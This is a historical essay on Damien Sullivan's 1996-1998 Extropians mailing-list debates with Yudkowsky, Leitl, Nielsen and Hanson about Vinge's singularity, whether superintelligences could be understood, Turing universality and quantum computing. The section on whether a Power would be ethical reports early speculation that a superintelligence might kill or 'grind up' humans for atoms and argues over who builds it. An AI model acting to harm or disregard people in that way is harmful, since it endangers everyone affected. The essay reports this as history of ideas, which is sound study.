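# Damien Sullivan on the singularity, AI takeoff and uploading

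## Damien Sullivan, the Extropians list and Vinge's singularity

In the 1990s, Damien R. Sullivan posted to the Extropians mailing list, where technological optimists discussed artificial intelligence, life extension and the far future. Much of the discussion concerned the Singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and progress becomes much harder to foresee or understand. Sullivan accepted that a computer could have a mind, and he expected change to be fast. But he disputed two conclusions that other members drew from this: that people could never understand a superintelligence (or "SI"), a mind far more capable than any human's, and that machines helping to design better machines would make progress explode. He also argued that companies and markets already do superhuman work.

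Readers of the old archives can easily confuse Sullivan with Damien Broderick, the Australian writer who published *The Spike*, a book about the singularity, in 1997. Both men posted to the list, sometimes in the same week and the same debate.

### The Extropians and their list

The Extropians coined "extropy" as an opposite to entropy, and the philosopher Max More was their best-known spokesman. More's Extropy Institute started the mailing list in 1991, and a successor called extropy-chat replaced it in the early 2000s. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) called the Extropians a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" of would-be immortals who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described them as futurists who wanted to advance every kind of technology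 as fast as possible, from the internet to genetic modification, and to get rid of governments.

Sullivan had trouble describing the extropians himself. In February 1998 his academic adviser lent him Gregory Stock's 1993 book *Metaman* and asked what the "extropians" he had mentioned were. In *Extro self-description*, Sullivan (1998) wrote that he could recognize an extropian within two paragraphs but could not easily define one. He could not recite the movement's official principles, and he thought his own idea of a rejuvenated Enlightenment sounded pretentious when explained to a stranger, so he fell back on "technophilic futurist libertarians".

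The regulars in the singularity debates included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, Eugene Leitl, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Members argued by email, usually quoting a few lines of an opponent's message and replying underneath. Sullivan's views survive mostly in these replies, and he never developed them into a treatise.

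Yudkowsky opened a second list, SL4, in 2000. The name stands for "shock level four", the top level of his scale for ranking ideas about the future by how far they depart from ordinary life, and the level where he placed the Singularity. Discussion there focused more on how to build a superintelligence and whether it would be safe, and Goertzel was among those who argued with Yudkowsky about it. The last relevant exchanges with Sullivan took place two years before SL4 began, so he had made his case before the argument moved there.

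### Sullivan as a poster

Sullivan wrote from an address at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In 1996 he used the name "Twirlip of Greymist", after Twirlip of the Mists, a correspondent in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) whose messages look like nonsense but turn out to be right. He signed *Re: Trans- vs. Non-human* (Sullivan 1996) "Damien R. Sullivan" under a header that carried the handle, so the name was certainly his.

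That message, of 6 December 1996, gives a fair idea of his manner. Another member, Steve Witham, had defined extropy as actively pushing for a better future. Sullivan answered that the definition was empty until somebody said what "better" meant, since a member of the Church of Euthanasia, who hopes for fewer humans or none, is also pushing for what he considers a better future. He was much ruder to a member who proposed to write an extropian companion to Christianity and gave a sample of his reasoning. Twirlip of Greymist (1996), in *Re: Extropianism as a World Meme*, asked him not to write the book if he could do no better.

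Sullivan knew Vinge's fiction well, and his doubts about Vinge's picture of the singularity did not come from ignorance or dislike of it. *A Fire Upon the Deep* divides the galaxy into zones that allow different levels of thought and technology. Godlike superintelligences called Powers live in the outermost zone, the Transcend, and list members used "Power" for something they expected to exist. In a May 1997 post, *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, Sullivan checked whether the speed at which the zones shrink fits the billions of years of galactic history in the plot (it does, if the speed is constant).

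Sullivan had doubts about the Singularity as early as November 1996, when he called it a label for a "vague, shifting, and possibly even gradational concept" in *Re: Zones of Thought*. He agreed with a complaint that others treated it as a magical, effortless and sudden change, and added that on this subject alone he felt like an "arch-conservative". A few weeks later, in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Twirlip of Greymist (1996) offered Yudkowsky a definition of his own, on which "Singularity" is a poetic term no more rigorously accurate than "sunrise" or "sunset". The comparison is apt because "sunrise" refers to something real but gets the astronomy wrong if taken literally.

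### What Vinge claimed

Vinge gave the idea its standard form at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could come about: a computer might become intelligent, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might merge so closely with their machines that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself.

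Vinge's argument for fast change starts from evolution. An animal species adapts mostly at the pace of natural selection, which can test a variation only by letting the animals that carry it live or die. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge reasoned that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap like the one between humans and the lower animals.

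A second argument came from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quoted at length. In the 1960s, Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an intelligent system improves itself or its successor, which then makes the next improvement. Good's premises establish that each machine can build a better one, but not how much better it will be or how long the work will take, and an explosion depends on both.

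Members of the list used "hard takeoff" for a very fast transition from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence, and "soft takeoff" for a gradual one. According to Hanson, Vinge's soft takeoff would last about a century, while Yudkowsky thought in 1998 that the last stage of a hard takeoff might take a fraction of a second. Vinge expected the change to be very fast but hoped for a slow one, which he thought far safer.

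Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human's running at a higher clock rate, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind and interested him more. He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. His claim about understanding comes from this comparison. If the new minds are to humans as humans are to dogs, extra time will not help humans follow what those minds think. He reported that science-fiction writers had already run into an "opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate honestly. The word "singularity" expresses the same idea, since in physics it means a place where a model that worked well elsewhere breaks down. Vinge later said that he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

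Vinge also described how the prediction could fail. If nobody automated the design work needed for further hardware improvements, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing in them would ever have "woken up". Vinge thought this would be a golden age and also an end of progress.

### Three claims under one word

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that writers were using "the singularity" for at least three different things, which he named Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality is the claim that technological progress will become so fast that its graph runs nearly straight up. Superintelligence is the claim that minds much more capable than human ones will exist. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards.

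Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but some could be true and others false. If superintelligence arrived and progress raced ahead, but the result was more or less what people expected, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misjudged its nature. Bostrom thought the question was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another. Vinge replied that superintelligence was central to his idea and that Verticality was only a plausible side effect.

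Bostrom thought Unpredictability was the doubtful claim in the set. It is a very strong claim, because it rules out any knowledge of the later world, and anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good outcome. He thought some things could be predicted with fair confidence. A superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if its makers avoided serious mistakes, it would keep the values they gave it. He granted that people might still be unable to imagine what life in such a world would be like.

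Sullivan did not dispute Superintelligence. In *Re: The Singularity*, a message of 22 July to Leitl and Hanson, Sullivan (1998) gave as examples Della Lu, an augmented woman in Vinge's novels, and the Minds, the vast artificial intellects that run the society in Iain M. Banks's Culture stories. He described such a being as "bigger and faster, but understandable". He was partly sceptical of Verticality. He allowed that beings who thought a thousand times faster than humans might appear and swamp everyone else, though he considered this neither inevitable nor especially likely, and he saw no reason why computer-aided design would turn steady exponential growth into an explosion.

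Failing to predict something is different from failing to understand it. Sullivan freely conceded that people in 1798 could not have predicted the world of 1898, and that people in 1898 could not have predicted the world of 1998. But a patient visitor from 1998 might still have been able to explain that world to someone from 1898. Sullivan denied that the future held thoughts no human could follow, even with time and a good explanation. His denial rests on his comprehensibility thesis, the claim that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings can understand the same range of things. He did not promise accurate forecasts or doubt that machines could outthink people.

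### Hanson's colloquium

Bostrom drew his distinctions for a written symposium that Hanson organised in 1998. Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity wandered so widely that nobody examined any one idea for long. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) therefore asked for comments only on the version that Vinge had published. His list of invitees had 34 names, including his own. It also included Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, but none of these five sent a comment.

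Thirteen people contributed to the colloquium: Hanson, Bostrom, Sullivan, More, Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Broderick, the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey and Mitchell Porter. Sullivan had written his essay for the list about two years earlier to argue against Yudkowsky's advocacy of the Singularity. When Hanson drew attention to it in July 1998, Sullivan replied that he had forgotten it and was "not even ashamed of it". It went into the colloquium with a short note on its origin.

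After Vinge answered each commentator, the Extropians list held an open discussion from 6 to 20 September. Sullivan used it to discuss matters his essay had barely touched. On 13 September he argued that the firms in a modern economy are already superintelligences of a kind. On 18 September he joined an argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether there would be runaway growth in computing power.

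The attempt to get everyone to debate the same claim failed, partly because Vinge was claiming less than he had seemed to. On 16 September he reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years' technical progress, and that the progress which followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He left everything else open. He wrote that if he had to bet, he would rank a very hard takeoff first, arising from networks of many small processors, and no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity. Hanson, who had supposed that Vinge held a specific theory that others could test, gave up. He concluded that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing and speed were not part of the concept and that Vinge would not defend them. Much of what Sullivan attacked was the stronger doctrine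 of Yudkowsky and other enthusiasts, so his arguments may succeed against that doctrine without refuting Vinge's two modest points.

Hanson preserved the comments, Vinge's replies and fifteen messages from the open discussion, two of them by Sullivan. *The Transhumanist Reader*, a 2013 anthology, reprinted part of the colloquium under its original title, including Damien Broderick's contribution but apparently not Sullivan's. Any account of Sullivan's position rests on his posts from 1996 to 1998, including the essay, though he may well have written about the subject elsewhere.

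## The 1996 dispute with Yudkowsky over minds beyond human understanding

In the autumn of 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, held a stronger version of Vinge's claim about understanding than Vinge did. On 13 November he wrote that "no mortal can imagine someone smarter", so people should leave to transhumans any problem that could arise only once transhumans existed. Five days later he announced a web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He hoped the essay would drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans.

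### Sullivan's argument from universal computers

Sullivan (1996) answered on 29 November in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*. He quoted the claim that Powers are beyond human comprehension and said he had seen nothing to show it was more than "religious faith".

Sullivan's argument starts from the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer step by step from a description of it, given enough time and memory. He thought that people, or at least many of them, can act as such machines, because someone with a pencil and enough paper can work through any program by hand. These machines differ in speed and memory, but all of them can eventually compute the same things. It also seemed to him that a computer could imitate the universe. Newton's successors had thought of the universe as a clock, a computer is a more complicated clock, and quantum mechanics seemed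 only to add some randomness. He therefore found it hard to see how the universe could produce a problem that people could not comprehend, apart from why it exists. He concluded that no Power could do anything that a "liberal-minded cosmopolitan" could not understand, given time and data.

Sullivan illustrated the point with hardware. Intel's Pentium chip of 1993 was far faster than its 8086 of 1978, but with patience and enough storage a programmer could make the 8086 do any calculation the Pentium could. He said the same of a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes, a ratio of about four thousand. An ordinary wristwatch can only keep time, however long one waits, because it cannot take a new program. Sullivan regarded the gap between any computer and a wristwatch as a difference in kind, and he saw no reason to believe in another such gap above humans.

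He allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for a human to hold in memory. This exception is larger than he made it sound, because a Turing machine is universal only if it never runs out of memory, and human brains run out quickly. A person could make up the shortage with paper and then certainly carry out the computation, but the dispute kept returning to whether that person would also understand it.

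Sullivan called the comprehensibility thesis "very vague" and said he might never know if he was wrong. Humans would presumably have trouble recognising thoughts beyond their reach, so the failure to find any is weak evidence that there are none. His thesis is therefore nearly as hard to test as the belief he was attacking, and he presented it as something he found himself believing.

### A blind man and an Escher picture

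Yudkowsky replied the next day. He claimed to have a "totally irrefutable answer" but said it was too early to give it, so he offered some refutable ones. He imagined a man who had lost his visual cortex as well as his sight, and who could no longer picture a flat surface or remember what seeing was like. Yudkowsky thought this man could comprehend a picture by M. C. Escher, but "only intellectually", by working out how each part of the picture limits the others. In the same way, Powers might casually invent things that a human with unlimited memory would need billions of lifetimes to understand, and then only distantly, as someone might trace the workings of the visual cortex neuron by neuron. He again said it was too early to comment on things that were totally incomprehensible.

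This was a partial retreat from "utter incomprehensibility", since the blind man does succeed in a way. But the example exposed a weakness in Sullivan's argument, because he had not explained what he meant by understanding. A man who can say which staircases connect but has no idea what the drawing looks like understands it in one ordinary sense of the word but not in another.

### The "Extropian Form Letter"

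That same evening Yudkowsky (1996), in *Extropian Form Letter*, asked for help with a pamphlet to introduce the Singularity to newcomers. Its working title was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough", and its fifteen-point outline began with the doubling of computer power and ended with the claim that history was about to end. Finney replied that by one definition people were already in the middle of a singularity, because their ancestors of a few thousand years ago would not understand most modern activities.

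Sullivan doubted it. He agreed that most ancient people would be terribly confused, but thought some flexible adults could have adjusted, and that a child from that time would presumably be no different from a child raised now. The child is a good example because, if an ancient baby could grow up to understand 1996, the confusion of ancient adults may come from their upbringing and is not evidence of a limit on human thought. Sullivan then asked whether the Singularity was supposed to be incomprehensible even to a human raised after it. In Vinge's stories "Original Sin" and "Just Peace", set after a singularity, the main human characters seem more or less unaugmented, and only their tools make no sense.

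Yudkowsky explained this by saying that no author, including Vinge, can write about beings smarter than himself. That may well be true of the stories, but it does not answer Sullivan's question about the child.

They also argued over the pamphlet's purpose. Yudkowsky wanted comments on the order of its points, not their truth, because its sole aim was to "infect a majority of the human race" with the idea. Sullivan, who admitted to a "low-level bias toward truth and honesty", objected that the people most worth reaching were the most likely to think about what they read. He said they would doubt the rest of the letter too if they found it silly to project the growth of computer power so far ahead.

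### BlooP, FlooP and GlooP

By 2 December other members were accusing Yudkowsky of worshipping the Singularity, and he replied that his confidence came from his own experience. He believed that some of his mental abilities were crippled and others unusually strong. Reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book on minds, mathematics and self-reference, had shown him how hard it is to follow somebody smarter, and years later he was still finding things in it that he had missed. He had also experienced the gap from the smarter side. While taking Prozac, which he said had switched off his creative abilities, he had spent days on a program that kept crashing. After he recovered, he fixed it in about fifteen minutes. He asked his readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times.

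Sullivan replied with an analogy from the same book, in which Hofstadter describes two programming languages, BlooP and FlooP, and asks whether there could be a third, GlooP.

In BlooP, a program must set an upper limit on the number of repetitions before it begins a loop, so every BlooP program eventually stops. For example, a BlooP program can test whether 91 is prime by dividing it by every number from 2 to 90. It will find that 7 divides 91, and it can never need more than 89 divisions.

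FlooP also permits loops with no limit. A FlooP program can take a number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. From 6 this takes eight steps (3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1). The programmer doesn't need to know the number of steps beforehand, and if some starting number never led to 1, the program would run forever. FlooP can compute everything BlooP can and some things BlooP cannot, and it is as powerful as a universal Turing machine.

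GlooP would be a language that could compute things FlooP cannot. For example, a GlooP program might correctly determine, for any FlooP program, whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program for a universal Turing machine can do this in every case. Computer scientists generally hold that FlooP can compute everything that a step-by-step procedure can, which would mean that GlooP does not exist.

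Sullivan cast Yudkowsky as BlooP, "with some peculiar advantage", and ordinary humans as FlooP, because he thought that they, or some of them, could act as universal machines. In this analogy, Yudkowsky sees a real difference between himself and FlooP and infers that there must be a GlooP just as far above FlooP. But there may be nothing above FlooP. Sullivan argued that one cannot extrapolate up a "damage gradient" and assume that ability keeps rising, because the gap between an impaired mind and a normal one is very little evidence of how capable a mind could be.

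Sullivan was not certain of this. He allowed that GlooP might exist, and said he did not yet know enough mathematics to appreciate a proof either way. The analogy works well as an objection to Yudkowsky's inference from his own case, but it is a weaker objection to his conclusion, because it describes a limit on what a machine can compute given unlimited time. A Power running on ordinary hardware would also be a FlooP, but it might still do in a second what would take a human a million years, so Yudkowsky's conclusion does not require a GlooP.

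### The Perceptual Transcend

In the same message Sullivan thanked Yudkowsky for two terms that expressed his view better than he had managed to. The "inventable" is what a mind could think of in practical time, and the "comprehensible" is what it could understand once shown. Sullivan expected Powers to be vastly better than humans at inventing, but equal in what they could comprehend.

Yudkowsky answered that evening with a theory of smartness that used the same terms. In his theory, a mind has a stock of "semantic primitives", the things it takes in at once, and it builds larger structures out of them. Its smartness depends on what it finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He compared the gap between the inventable and the comprehensible to the gap between P and NP in complexity theory. P contains the problems a computer can solve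 quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a large sudoku, which may be very hard to fill in but is easy to check once completed.

A Perceptual Transcend is a step after which everything a mind could previously only understand becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything it could previously invent becomes obvious. The structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. Learning to read gives a faint idea of this, as a child who once spelled out words letter by letter comes to see each word whole. Yudkowsky imagined the same change happening to all human knowledge, so that a mind could take it in at a glance, the way people take in a picture.

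Yudkowsky, who said he had invented the idea in about thirty seconds, thought such a mind would be fairly easy to build, given enormous computing power, by automating each structure until it worked as a primitive. He left open whether it would then form qualitatively new kinds of thought. Even if it could not, he argued, it could build structures of the old kind out of the new primitives, and that would be enough to make it a Power. Human brains could not comprehend its primitives and "could only simulate" them through billions of years of labour. He concluded that Turing-equivalence was "practically irrelevant".

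Sullivan had already addressed the Perceptual Transcend in his opening message, where he recalled a picture in Hofstadter's book of a branching tree inside a square that stands for all truths. If the tree is everything humans have learned, a newborn Power might find every branch obvious and quickly grow several more layers of twigs. But it would still be inside the square, and a broad-minded human with enough time and desire could perhaps follow it there.

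### Simulation and understanding

On 9 December, Sullivan wrote, "You've just conceded my points, or I've never understood yours." He had taken the strong doctrine to be that Powers would work on a level utterly beyond human comprehension, which would be false if humans could simulate a Power at all, even over billions of years. Sullivan accepted Vinge's point about the speeded-up dog but denied that it applied to people. A dog's mind could run for a billion years without arriving at human thought, because a dog is not a universal machine. Many simple Turing machines likewise can never imitate a universal one. He wrote that humans could understand what a Power invented and, given even longer, could invent it themselves.

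Yudkowsky had conceded that a human with unlimited time and memory could reproduce, step by step, anything his Powers did, which is hard to reconcile with the Powers being utterly incomprehensible. But he had not conceded the comprehensibility thesis, since he said explicitly that people could simulate the new primitives without comprehending them. Sullivan moved from "we can simulate them" to "we could understand it" without arguing for the step, which Nielsen and Yudkowsky both attacked in 1998. Even a mind that can inspect its own workings can carry out a computation without being aware of what it amounts to. Yudkowsky later observed in *Singularity Fun Theory* that such a mind would need a huge number of further computations to bring each of its computations to high-level awareness.

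Sullivan, too, conceded that Turing-equivalence might be practically irrelevant between a human and a brain a thousand kilometres across. For anyone with a normal lifespan, that is most of what Yudkowsky wanted, because an explanation that takes a billion years to follow is useless to them.

Yudkowsky's comparison with P and NP suits Sullivan's side of the argument rather better than his own, and Sullivan could have made more of it. By definition, a solution to a problem in NP is quick to check, however long it took to find. If a Power's inventions were like that, a human might follow them without spending billions of years simulating the mind that produced them. Checking an answer is still not the same as understanding it, though, and some of a Power's results might have no short explanation.

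Yudkowsky came closest to answering Sullivan in a reply to someone else. John K. Clark (1996) had asked him how causality in computers differed from causality in human thinking. On 9 December Yudkowsky compared this to the difference between a computer and MYCIN, an expert system for medical diagnosis. Two days later he told his questioner, evidently Clark again, that human causal reasoning might well run on a Turing machine. He argued that the important question was how it worked, and that "a Universal Turing Machine" didn't answer it. The same point applies to Sullivan's argument. Two minds may both run on universal computers and still differ in what they can grasp, as a spreadsheet differs from a chess program on the same machine. Sullivan could reply that a human, unlike a spreadsheet, can take on a new program, but he would then have to show that a person can learn to think like a Power,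 not just carry out its instructions.

### The singularity Sullivan would accept

Yudkowsky had also asked what basis Sullivan had for claiming that there would be no Singularity. Sullivan pointed out that he had not claimed this. He had challenged only the "super-strong Singularity", with its Powers on a level humans could never comprehend, and had already described an event he would call a singularity.

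The event involves FreeCell, a solitaire card game that came with Microsoft Windows and numbered its deals. Players had solved nearly all of them, but number 11982 was notorious because no one had solved it. Sullivan imagined someone who turns the Earth into "gray goo", a mass of self-replicating microscopic machines, organises the goo into a new brain for himself, and uses it to solve deal 11982. Sullivan found this comprehensible, and obviously possible to invent, since he had just invented it. He would still call it a singularity ("Very singular"). He also thought the word had a technical use for science-fiction writers, because people might understand a future afterwards that they could not have invented beforehand.

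### Whether a Power would be ethical

The scenario is a joke, but it ends with everyone else dead, and the two men disagreed about how much that mattered. On 2 December Yudkowsky had argued that people feared Powers would treat them as insignificant because humans had evolved a paranoia about being replaced, which Powers had no reason to share. He could not disprove that unethical Powers were possible, but his "professional opinion" was that any Power smart enough to threaten humanity would be bound by the Meaning of Life.

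Sullivan asked who was doing the valuing. He put the value of his own life at roughly infinite and that of a million strangers at "somewhat low", and supposed that each stranger would likewise value their own life far above his. The arrival of Powers would not change what his life was worth to him, but he asked what it would be worth to them, given that to him the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him.

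Yudkowsky replied that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. If a tissue is already at hand, crossing the room is pointless, so a mind gains by questioning whether its goals are justified. Most chains of human goals end in something that evolution or upbringing supplied without justifying it. Yudkowsky defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself and depends on no other. Because it would not depend on anyone's history, it would hold for every mind. A Power that questioned all its goals would form this concept and look for such a goal, and if what it found could override its built-in goals, the Power would be ethical. He therefore opposed building in anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which might backfire. If human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he did not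 care, "ethically speaking", whether Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

Sullivan expected no answer to the question of life's meaning, writing, "Life lives and breeds." He also noticed that Yudkowsky assumed a Power that found the Meaning would behave ethically, even though Yudkowsky did not know what the Meaning was.

This gap is serious because nothing in the argument shows that a self-justifying goal exists, or that it would involve keeping humans alive if a Power found it. Eric Watt Forste, another member, doubted that life's many meanings reduce to one measure. He also argued that if anything justifies itself then everything does, so the term is empty. Yudkowsky fairly replied that some sentences refer to themselves, and it does not follow that all of them do. His argument for self-justifying goals was weaker. He reasoned that since something exists, there must be self-justifying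 causes, and that by analogy there "may be" self-justifying goals. That conclusion is much more tentative than his assurance to Sullivan that the Powers "won't knock us off".

The disagreement bore on a practical question that had come up during the quarrel over the pamphlet, which was whether it matters who builds a Power. It hardly matters if every sufficiently intelligent Power discovers the same ethics. Sullivan thought it might matter a great deal, even if Yudkowsky was right about the Singularity. In his view, everyone would die if Nazi scientists set it off. Paranoid survivalists would also kill everyone, or at least keep them under very tight control. With "nice" people in charge, he might survive and perhaps even become a Power himself.

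Yudkowsky later abandoned his early view. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he wrote that "Eliezer1997" was wrong and called his mysterious view of morality an embarrassing error. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), he recalled thinking that a generic superintelligence could reason about right and wrong and was bound to reach the correct answer because it was superintelligent. He had avoided thinking too hard about where it would get a procedure for doing so if he could not write one into its initial program.

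## The 1998 objections to Sullivan's argument from computation

The argument about understanding resumed in July 1998, after Moss (1998), in *The Singularity*, told the list that he kept hearing the word but was not sure what it meant. Sullivan replied that he had trouble believing in superintelligences that people could not understand at all. He readily accepted minds that were too fast to follow, or that combined Einstein, Feynman, Bach, Turing and Darwin. But he did not believe in "the magical SI", and he found it a bit incoherent to expect one from AI research. The case for AI draws on the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a universal Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Enthusiasts used this to argue that a computer could have a mind, and then expected that mind to do something no Turing machine could.

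Leitl replied on 22 July that insects perceive infinitely more than viroids, which are infectious scraps of RNA simpler than any virus. He therefore thought it presumptuous to suppose that nothing could exceed humans by a similar margin. He could not believe in a superintelligence that he could meaningfully understand, because then either it would not be a superintelligence or he would be its peer. He called the singularity a prediction horizon. The new minds might be magical or obey some simple laws, but nobody could tell which beforehand.

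Leitl's remark about peers comes close to making superintelligences incomprehensible by definition. Under that definition, Sullivan could accept that a mind might outdo every human at everything and still not count as believing in superintelligence. Sullivan himself suggested that he and Leitl were using different definitions.

Sullivan also thought that the phrase "prediction horizon" combined two separate problems. One is that nobody can say how the next century will turn out, and science-fiction writers regularly get it wrong. The other, which worried Vinge, is that writers would be unable to imagine any possibilities at all. Sullivan thought they could imagine plenty, and that people could also predict some limits on what the future would be like. With enough practice they might even come close to what actually happened, though they would not know it at the time. He pointed out that Benjamin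 Franklin had thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead in the hope of reviving them. He also thought that whatever did happen could very likely be explained to people afterwards.

Sullivan gave the same reason as in 1996, that a person can act as a universal Turing machine, "Unless we run out of memory." In his words, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". This is not true of emulation in general, since a desktop computer can emulate a pocket calculator but not vice versa. His claim holds only if the person and the computer are both universal machines and the person has enough paper to make up for a small memory. He did not know whether he could prove his opponents thoroughly inconsistent. He insisted that a detailed understanding would still be understanding, though he conceded that it might be obsolete by the time it came. He compared this to an old 8086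 chip trying to crack codes that a much later chip changed every day.

Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on emulation. AI, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind have produced many concepts for describing minds, which people can use to imagine a "zoo" of possible minds and work out which kinds somebody might want to build. Anyone who expects incomprehensible gods must suppose that researchers in all these fields have missed the important concepts because human minds cannot grasp them. Hanson thought that "given enough of us and enough time" people could understand just about anything important. His position relies on general concepts and on many people sharing the work, so it does not require anyone to trace a superintelligence's thoughts step by step.

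### Nielsen on physical resources

Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing, accepted that all universal Turing machines can compute the same functions, but objected that different kinds of computer may need very different amounts of time, memory and matter to compute them. His example was a quantum computer with a few hundred qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit's state assigns each of these values a number, called an amplitude, which determines the chance of measuring that value. Two qubits have four possible readings (00, 01, 10 and 11), so their joint state needs four amplitudes, and every further qubit doubles the number. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the roughly one billion amplitudes for thirty qubits fit in the memory of a good laptop, while the 10^15 or so for fifty qubits take up some 18 million gigabytes. An ordinary description of 300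 qubits needs 2^300 amplitudes, or about 2 × 10^90. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a classical computer that stored one amplitude on every atom would run out of atoms at around 266 qubits, and would need the atoms of some twenty billion universes for 300.

None of this enlarges the set of computable functions. The rules for updating the amplitudes are ordinary arithmetic, and a Turing machine with endless tape could apply them one at a time to compute the answer to any accuracy. A programmer can save memory by working out each contribution to the answer separately, adding it to a running total and discarding it. But the number of contributions also grows exponentially in a long quantum computation, so this method would take an impossible amount of time instead of an impossible amount of memory. Nielsen called the argument plausible but not watertight, because mathematicians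 had not ruled out a classical shortcut.

Sullivan's comparison between the 8086 and the Pentium, in which extra time and storage made up the difference, does not cover quantum computers. If the brain is a classical device, as Nielsen assumed, the universe does not have enough time or paper for a person to trace what 300 qubits can do. Sullivan could still correctly say that a human with unlimited time and memory would manage it, but such a human could not exist.

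The next day, Hanson asked whether this was the relevant kind of incomprehensibility. He argued that people already understood a good deal about quantum computers without having any to play with, and would presumably learn more. Nielsen agreed that it was not, and that trying to envision a future with such machines was very worthwhile. He only wanted to show that the laws of nature may allow some "thought processes" that humans cannot follow in detail, even in principle, but he still held that this was enough to invalidate Sullivan's thesis.

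Nielsen's own example, Shor's algorithm, shows how much understanding remains possible. The algorithm factors large numbers on a quantum computer by using a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 15, which gives 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again. The pattern repeats every four steps, so one raises 7 to half of four, which gives 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50, which share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15. For a number hundreds of digits long, the pattern may be far too long to find by listing the remainders, but a quantum computer can find its length by making the amplitudes for wrong answers largely cancel out. A human invented the algorithm and proved that it works, even though no human could follow all those amplitudes.

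Nielsen compared this to thermodynamics, which describes a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule. He thought people needed a similar framework for making general statements about superintelligences, even when they couldn't grasp the details. This view is much more favorable to Sullivan than Nielsen's verdict on the thesis suggests, but it gives a different reason for optimism than Sullivan's. People understand Shor's algorithm because it has a short explanation, not because a person can in theory emulate any computer.

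The advantage of quantum computers is also limited. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted in September, Nielsen cited a theorem that a quantum computer searching an unstructured list must consult it about as many times as the square root of its length. It could therefore search a trillion entries in roughly a million steps, but 2^300 entries would still take about 10^45 steps. Many problems would be as hopeless for a Power with a quantum computer as they are for humans.

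Sullivan does not seem to have answered Nielsen. He sent his long reply to Leitl eighteen minutes after Nielsen's first message, without mentioning it, and may not have read it by then. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, announced on 17 August that the colloquium comments were online. In his contribution, Sullivan repeated the thesis in the same words as before and did not mention quantum computers.

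### Yudkowsky's complexity barrier

In *Singularity Analysis*, a reply to several of the colloquium's contributors, Yudkowsky (1998) used the term "complexity barrier" for the existence of processes that the human brain cannot understand. He took Sullivan to be claiming that a finite level of intelligence is enough to understand anything, if necessary by working through every step on paper, even over a billion lifetimes. He called this a mathematical theory and "flat wrong", but added that being flat wrong is far better than being too vague to be wrong.

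Yudkowsky's counterexample is a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10^18) states can produce. A Turing machine's states are, roughly, the entries in its table of instructions, so the process has no short program. A person with unlimited paper and time could still carry out the instructions. But the brain has only about 10^14 synapses (the connections between its cells), or one for every ten thousand states. Yudkowsky concluded that a person could understand small pieces of the process but never the behaviour of the whole, and that the brain would run the program without understanding it, just as silicon atoms make up a chip without understanding it.

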